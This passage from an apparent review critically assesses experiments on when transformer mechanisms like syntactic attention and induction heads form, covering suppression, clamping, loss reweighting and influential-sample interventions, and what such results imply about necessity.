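A large Δ makes the rule imprecise. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with Δ = 5,000 steps. With that Δ and a logistic rise of w = 200, the quantity the rule maximizes stays within 1.5% of its peak for 3,000 steps, from about 4,000 to 1,000 steps before the midpoint. A little noise could put the onset anywhere in that range.

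These are the averages at step 100,000, with standard errors:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step give about 13 billion.)

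With suppression throughout training, neither parse accuracy nor BLiMP had a clear onset. This is expected for parse accuracy, since the penalty acts directly on the attention it measures. BLiMP is the more informative test, and Chen and colleagues conclude from it that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar.

"Necessary" is too strong a word here, because the suppressed models still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the controls, so they kept about 70% of the ability. The paper reports the difference as significant in a one-sided Welch test, but the rounded values in the table give p ≈ 0.07, so its significance depends on digits that the table doesn't show.

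The penalty may also have removed more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalizing attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues compare the effect to treating the text as an unordered bag of words. A second penalty, on attention between equally close but grammatically unrelated words, would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to syntax.

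Promoting syntactic attention didn't improve BLiMP accuracy, and it made the loss much worse. So the study supports only a claim about suppression. Over three seeds, a permanent penalty on syntactic attention removed the abrupt rise in BLiMP accuracy and left accuracy somewhat lower at step 100,000.

### Parts of the circuit supplied ready-made

Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a task where it sees two images with labels, then a third image from one of the two classes, and has to label it. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find the answer in the context. Before the transition, it splits its probability evenly between the two labels it has just seen, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The loss then drops to nearly zero.

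Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the circuit to the values that a finished circuit would produce. They left only one second-layer head active to keep the circuit simple.

| Supplied ready-made | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar transition |
| The whole first-layer part | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
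| The copying part | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer part and copying | Nearly exponential fall |
| First-layer part and matching | Exponential fall |

They conclude that three parts interact to produce the transition: a first-layer part that passes on the previous token, a part that matches the current token to its earlier occurrence, and a part that copies the answer to the output. In the second row, supplying perfect attention to the previous token from the start hardly changed the shape of the transition, because the network still had to learn to pass the information on. Attention to the previous token may therefore be a poor measure of progress.

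A toy model in the paper explains why several parts learned together produce a plateau. In a simplified version, each part is a single number, and training minimizes

½ (1 − abc)²

Under gradient descent, a grows at the rate (1 − abc) · bc, and b and c grow in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, each grows very slowly because the other two are small, and the plateau lasts about 100 units of time. With c fixed at 1, the plateau lasts about 5 units. With b and c both fixed at 1, a approaches 1 exponentially from the start, with no plateau.

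Singh and colleagues then used clamping to explain why the transition came later with more image classes and with more labels. The two delays look much the same in the full network's loss curve, but clamping the other parts showed that more classes slowed matching and not copying, while more labels did the reverse.

The study uses loss curves to measure how long the transitions lasted, without stating a rule for doing so. The differences in duration are large enough that most reasonable rules would probably give the same order. A greater limitation is that a clamped network has an easier problem to solve. The experiment identifies three parts that have to develop together for a plateau to appear on this task, with one active head in the second layer. It does not test whether the same parts set the timing in a language model.

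### Extra weight on induction tokens for 500 steps

Lee and colleagues asked whether the same kind of data has different effects at different points in training. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps on the Pile, a large text dataset. In each run with an intervention, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. An induction token is the second token of a pair that has already occurred in the context.

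The windows started at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. The paper reports five runs but lists six windows, so there were presumably six intervened runs and one control. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order.

Lee and colleagues predicted the results from a quantity they could measure in the control:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on two tokens, and the covariance is taken over many slightly different versions of the network near one checkpoint. If the two losses tend to fall together, the Bayesian influence function (BIF) is negative, and training on one token should help with the other. The BIF between induction tokens decreased slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that, so Lee and colleagues expected extra weight to help more in the later windows.

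| Start of window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1,000 | Formed late or failed to form properly |
| 2,000 | Little change in timing, but the score stayed high for longer |
| 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 | Formed earlier |

The heads formed at about step 7,000 in the control and as early as step 5,000 in the intervened runs, about 2,000 steps earlier. But the paper doesn't define "formed". It also reports that the control's score peaked at step 9,000, and using the peak as the onset would give a different shift. For the window from step 4,000 to 4,500, the paper describes a rapid spike in the score within the window, which doesn't fit an earliest onset of 5,000 unless forming means more than spiking. Defining onset by a threshold and a required duration would resolve both ambiguities.

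Lee and colleagues attribute the differences only to the timing of the intervention because the runs share their initial weights and data order. But even a tiny disturbance can change a run's course, so some of the shift might have occurred with any change to the loss at that step. A useful control would give extra weight to the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the same window.

The order of the results is harder to explain by chance. If timing made no difference, a random ordering of two delays, one near-zero effect and three advances over the six windows would match this one once in 60 times. This is fair evidence that timing mattered for this seed, but it can't be used to estimate how much the shift would vary across seeds.

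The extra weight on induction tokens also leaves relatively less for other tokens. If induction tokens made up 20% of the text, multiplying their loss by four would raise their share of the total weight to 50%. An early window might then delay induction because the network learns other things more slowly, including things that induction needs. Comparing the runs at equal loss on other tokens would help test this. Lee and colleagues tracked only the highest-scoring head, so their result is about how heads form and doesn't show whether copying itself came earlier.

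### Removing or repeating influential samples

Chen, Luo and Pan looked for the individual training samples that do most to build an induction head. They estimated the influence of a sample z as

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

where L(z) is the loss on the sample, and f measures how strongly the head promotes the tokens it should copy on repeated random sequences. H describes the curvature of the loss, and all derivatives are with respect to the head's own weights. A positive value means that giving the sample slightly more weight should strengthen the head. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings.

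They then retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In a window around the emergence of the heads, they either ignored the gradients from the most influential samples (at most 10% of the data) or inserted extra copies of them. Removing these samples delayed or suppressed the rise in the prefix-matching score, and repeating them made it happen earlier. Doing the same with random samples had little effect, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

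The random controls are a strength of this study, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues lacks them. But Chen, Luo and Pan also call the influential samples necessary for the circuit to develop, and their own curves show that the heads eventually reached similar scores whether they removed or repeated the samples. The samples therefore changed how fast the heads formed but were not required for them to form.

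The lack of an onset rule matters most for the two larger models. When Chen, Luo and Pan repeated influential samples, the score in these models first dropped and then rose sooner. The onset could therefore appear delayed with a low threshold and advanced with a higher one.

A further experiment used synthetic samples that imitated the patterns in the influential ones. At the end of the intervention window, scores were 9.8% to 15.8% higher than in the controls. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the score was 0.485 instead of 0.432. These are differences in score at a single step, so they can't show whether the rise came earlier, was steeper or ended higher.

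### Steady accumulation or a critical window?

Chen, Luo and Pan interpret the formation of induction heads as steady accumulation. In their view, the network gathers evidence from all its data until it reaches a critical amount, and influential samples only shorten the wait. They give three reasons:

- Influential samples were spread evenly over training, with no cluster near the transition.
- When they replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later stages, the heads developed better than with random replacements.
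- The score still rose when they masked 95% of the samples in the window.

The third result shows that no small set of samples triggers the transition. It fits less well with the idea that the number of tokens determines when the transition comes, because masking 95% of the data should then slow progress about twentyfold. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to whole runs predicts that with one-twentieth of the batch, induction heads should need only about three times as many updates (20^0.37). A visible rise in the score fits a threefold slowdown better than a twentyfold one, so accumulated updates may describe the timing better than accumulated tokens.

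The second result is compatible with the critical window that Lee and colleagues report, because the two studies varied different things. Chen, Luo and Pan changed where the samples came from and always inserted them at the same point in training, while Lee and colleagues changed when the extra weight applied. Samples from any stage could work equally well, provided they are inserted at the right time.

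If the network steadily accumulates evidence, extra weight on induction tokens during the first 1,500 steps should make induction heads form earlier, or at worst have no effect. Lee and colleagues found that it delayed or disrupted the heads' formation. Their result comes from one seed of a very small model, so it is not enough to reject steady accumulation. A direct test would insert the same influential samples at several points in training, with several seeds and random samples as a control.

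Chen, Luo and Pan also found that in-context learning improved or worsened together with the induction heads. They call this causal evidence that the heads drive in-context learning, while acknowledging that hidden confounders are possible. For example, training on repetitive text favors every mechanism that uses repetition, so the samples could have improved in-context learning partly through mechanisms other than the induction heads. The experiment therefore shows that the data caused both changes, but not that one change caused the other.

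### When the network finds another route

A network that cannot form its usual mechanism may learn the same behaviour in another way. Because of this compensation, the onset of the behaviour can be a poor measure of how important the mechanism is.

Suppose that either of two mechanisms, A and B, is enough for a behaviour, and that they would form at steps T_A and T_B. The behaviour then appears at

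T_behaviour = min(T_A, T_B)

If T_A is 5,000 and T_B is 6,000, an intervention that prevents A delays the behaviour by only 1,000 steps, although the onset of A has moved to infinity. If T_B is 50,000, the same intervention delays the behaviour by 45,000 steps. Until step 6,000, A contributes equally to the behaviour in both control networks. The delay therefore measures how far behind the next route is, and is a poor measure of how much the control relies on A. If training ends at step 40,000, the behaviour never appears after the intervention in the second case, which could be mistaken for proof that it is impossible without A.

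The two mechanisms may also compete, in which case preventing A could speed up B. If B then forms at step 4,500, the behaviour appears 500 steps early without its usual mechanism.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the models never had the usual jump in it, but they still learned much of what BLiMP tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. The loss also improved abruptly at about step 6,000, well before the usual drop at 20,000 to 30,000, and for a while it was lower than the control's. They attribute this to an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention.

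The intervention's apparent effect therefore depends on which of the three measures is used. It abolished the transition in parse accuracy. It removed the abrupt rise in BLiMP accuracy but left most of the ability that BLiMP measures. A researcher who looked only at the loss could report that the transition came more than 10,000 steps earlier, but this would be a different transition.

### Temporary suppression

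To separate the two strategies, Chen and colleagues also suppressed syntactic attention only at the beginning of training. They set the penalty weight λ to 0.001, then to zero at a chosen step. After that, the penalty no longer acts on the attention weights, so parse accuracy is a fair measure again.

The direction of the effect depended on how long the suppression lasted. Brief suppression made syntactic attention emerge earlier than in the controls, with a larger jump. Longer suppression made the jump later and smaller, and still longer suppression left no clear jump. A study that tested only one duration could have reported an advance, a delay or an abolished transition.

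Performance, however, was worst in models where the penalty ended during the alternative strategy's own transition, around step 6,000. When the penalty ended later, syntactic attention didn't recover, but the loss and language test results were only modestly worse. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared all the models 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so differences in the amount of normal training don't explain it.

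The models with late release are the clearest case of compensation. They did not develop syntactic attention even after they were free to, possibly because the alternative strategy already provided much of the benefit and left little pressure to learn the usual one. The onset of the mechanism had moved beyond the end of the observed training, while the behaviour was much less impaired.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a network cannot go through the usual transition after the alternative one. But these runs were observed for at most 300,000 steps, so a later jump remains possible.

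The evidence for a benefit from brief suppression is weaker than the evidence for the change in timing. Ending suppression at step 3,000 gave a loss of 1.75 instead of 1.77 at step 100,000, but Chen and colleagues chose this duration because it had the lowest loss at that same checkpoint, which biases the comparison in its favour. The paper reports a significant difference, but the rounded values give a one-sided p of about 0.12, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The experiment does show that a network can go without syntactic attention for its first 3,000 steps with no measurable loss in grammar. Its BLiMP accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.74 without suppression.

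### What each combination says about necessity

Suppose an intervention targets a mechanism, and researchers date both the mechanism and the behaviour. The combination of results limits what they can conclude:

| Mechanism | Behaviour | What this shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or much later | Almost unchanged | The network can learn the behaviour without the measured mechanism | Whether the control uses the mechanism |
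| Absent | Later or weaker | Another route exists, but it is slower or worse | How much the control relies on the mechanism |
| Absent | Absent | No other route succeeded within this training budget | Whether one would succeed later, and whether the intervention damaged something else |
| Later | Later by the same factor | The behaviour may depend on the mechanism | Whether the intervention slowed both separately |
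| Earlier | Unchanged | The mechanism was not what held the behaviour back | Whether the behaviour needs the mechanism |

Chen and colleagues' suppression experiments belong mostly in the second row. A badly aimed intervention would also produce the result in the third row, which looks like the best evidence of necessity. For example, a penalty strong enough to stop all learning would remove both the mechanism and the behaviour. Researchers who claim necessity should therefore show that unrelated abilities still develop on schedule.

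Removing the mechanism from a finished control network tests whether the control uses it, which is the question in the first two rows. This can give a different result from intervening during training, because a finished network can no longer learn another route and may fail without a mechanism that it could easily have replaced. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a structure may be left over from early training and so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage, even if it no longer does anything useful.

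The opposite also happens. Removing one head at a time can make heads look unimportant because a trained network can contain spare copies. Singh and colleagues trained a network in which several second-layer heads performed induction. Turning off any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. With only the strongest head left on, accuracy was still 98%.

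In another experiment, Singh and colleagues left only one second-layer head active throughout training. Each head learned the task alone, but the transition came later than in the full network. So no particular head was necessary, but the network still solved the task by induction. "The network compensated" can mean either that another head took over the same mechanism or that a different mechanism took over. Only the second is evidence against the original mechanism being necessary.

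The architecture can affect whether a different mechanism is available. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to perform induction. One head finds earlier copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and a later head attends one position further along. This route does not need a head that attends to the previous token, but it does need the network's internal state to contain positional information. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not have that information in their internal state. An intervention that blocked previous-token heads might therefore prevent induction in those models but only delay it in GPT-2.
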